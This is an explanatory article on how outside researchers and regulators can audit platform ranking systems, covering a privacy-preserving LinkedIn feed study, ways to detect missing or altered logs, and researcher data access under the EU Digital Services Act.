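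Nobody had built the system when Imana and colleagues proposed it. It relies on the platform to run the same software for auditors as for real users. They give several reasons to expect platforms to be honest, including legal penalties, and cite the consequences for Volkswagen after it broke emissions rules. But the example also gives reason for doubt, because Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when they detected a test, and a special interface for auditors would make a test very easy to detect.

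### What 70 million feed records could show

LinkedIn ran outside researchers' code on its feed records as part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the method, which uses software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The researcher writes code using mock data, then the company reviews the research question and the code before running it.

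In the LinkedIn study, four researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom queried roughly 70 million feed records. Each record described only the top-ranked post in one session, according to OpenDP, the project that supplied the privacy software. The researchers could calculate how often each industry came first, but they had no data on lower-ranked posts. They could therefore measure exposure only by assuming that people read one post and stop, and more records of the same kind would not have removed that limitation.

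*Private Map-Secure Reduce* reports that technology, finance and law had two to three times the share of posts that US employment figures would suggest, and presents this as evidence that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias. But the difference may arise because lawyers and programmers are more likely than cleaners to use LinkedIn and post there. To isolate the ranker's effect, the researchers would have to compare the top posts with all the posts the ranker could have chosen.

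OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* also compares LinkedIn with the French video site Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. The comparison shows a difference in concentration, but it doesn't show whether either site favored a particular group.

The arrangement also had practical drawbacks. Code that worked on the small, tidy mock data sometimes failed on the real data, which had many extreme values. The researchers had to learn about the real data from the answers to their queries, and LinkedIn limited how much each query could reveal, which also limited the precision of the answers. OpenMined staff wrote the technical report, so they were independent of LinkedIn but had an interest in showing that the tool worked.

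The method could still answer the question about women's exposure, but LinkedIn would have to include every displayed post with its position, its time on screen, and at least an estimate of the author's gender. The researchers could then request women's share of screen time and of eligible posts. The main obstacle seems to be getting the company's permission. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment so far, the company could reject any question, and suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important ones.

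### How would anyone notice missing or altered records?

A company that controls the logs could delete inconvenient ones or let the auditor test a different ranker from the one in use. Beers and Toner list protections against both as possible future features of OpenMined's software.

Part of the technology for such a check exists. In a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, OpenMined put a small, public AI model and a test into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. In a ranking audit, such a certificate would show that the operator hadn't altered the calculation, but not that the logs were complete when the operator loaded them.

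Outsiders could test whether the operator's logs are complete by creating some of the records themselves. Suppose an auditor's volunteers make 60 searches and save what they see, without the operator knowing who they are. The auditor later looks up those searches in the logs. If the operator had deleted a random 5% of its records, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 was missing. The operator would have to let the auditor look up the volunteers' individual accounts, with their consent, because noise added to protect privacy would otherwise hide a single missing record.

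The same volunteers could confirm that random swaps appeared on their screens. The auditor would specify which positions to swap and generate the random numbers, so the operator couldn't choose which searches to alter. Readers would still have to trust the operator's count of clicks, but the operator would find it harder to replace the requested experiment with a more convenient one. A large service could quickly collect the few thousand searches needed for each pair of positions.

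Outsiders have helped design experiments on platforms before, including the 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram. According to Ibrahim and Girmay's summary, switching consenting users to a chronological feed substantially changed what they saw but had little effect on their attitudes. Those experiments changed whole feeds, so they measured the effect of ranking on users. Swapping single positions would be a smaller intervention and more useful for measuring exposure.

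### What European law allows researchers to request

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. LinkedIn is among them, but a specialised hiring site could easily have too few users for those rules to apply.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, taking into account the design of their recommender systems. The risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. The article doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or require exposure figures, so a company can choose how to assess this risk.

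Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits. The auditor must have access to all relevant data and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The opinion concerns compliance with the Act, which sets no target share of exposure for any group, so a positive opinion doesn't mean that a ranking is fair.

The first audits also relied heavily on the companies being audited. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how auditors checked compliance with two legal articles on recommender systems, which require companies to explain the main criteria for recommendations and to offer an option not based on profiling. Several companies supplied their own definitions of the legal terms, and TikTok's definition of "easily accessible" was redacted. YouTube's auditor checked that changing a user's settings changed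 the recommendations, while Facebook's seems to have relied mostly on documents. X's auditor cut back its planned testing because the necessary experts weren't available. The audit reports contained little information about the data behind their conclusions.

Article 40 is more promising for someone who wants to measure exposure. Regulators can demand data and explanations of how a recommender system works. Under Article 40(4), researchers at universities and other research organisations can also apply for internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Their research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them. If a regulator approves, it sends the request to the company. The company then has 15 days to ask for a change,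 either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must suggest an alternative.

A delegated act setting out the detailed procedure has applied since 29 October 2025. It gives examples of data that researchers may request, including individual users' histories of what they saw and how they engaged with it, data about recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. Viewing or click data by position and the results of past swap experiments would fit that description. A researcher would still have to show that the request was necessary and proportionate. A study of whether LinkedIn's search disadvantages women in the EU seems a plausible candidate, because non-discrimination is one of the rights that Article 34 covers.

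However, the right covers access to data and does not let researchers require new experiments. If a company has never randomised the order of its results, a researcher could receive all the data they requested and still not know how user attention is distributed.

It is unclear whether anyone has yet obtained viewing or click data by position through Article 40(4). The outside audits by Behzad and colleagues and by Ibrahim and Girmay both relied on what the services displayed.

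Two enforcement actions in late 2025 concerned a different part of the article, which gives researchers access to public data. In October, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. In December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstacles to researchers' access. Enforcing this access should make it easier to collect posts and public view counts, but it doesn't give researchers the private logs they would need to estimate attention.

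In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, still a proposal when Beers and Toner wrote in 2025, would give researchers similar access to internal data. The National Science Foundation would vet the researchers and their projects, and the law would cover platforms with at least 25 million monthly users.
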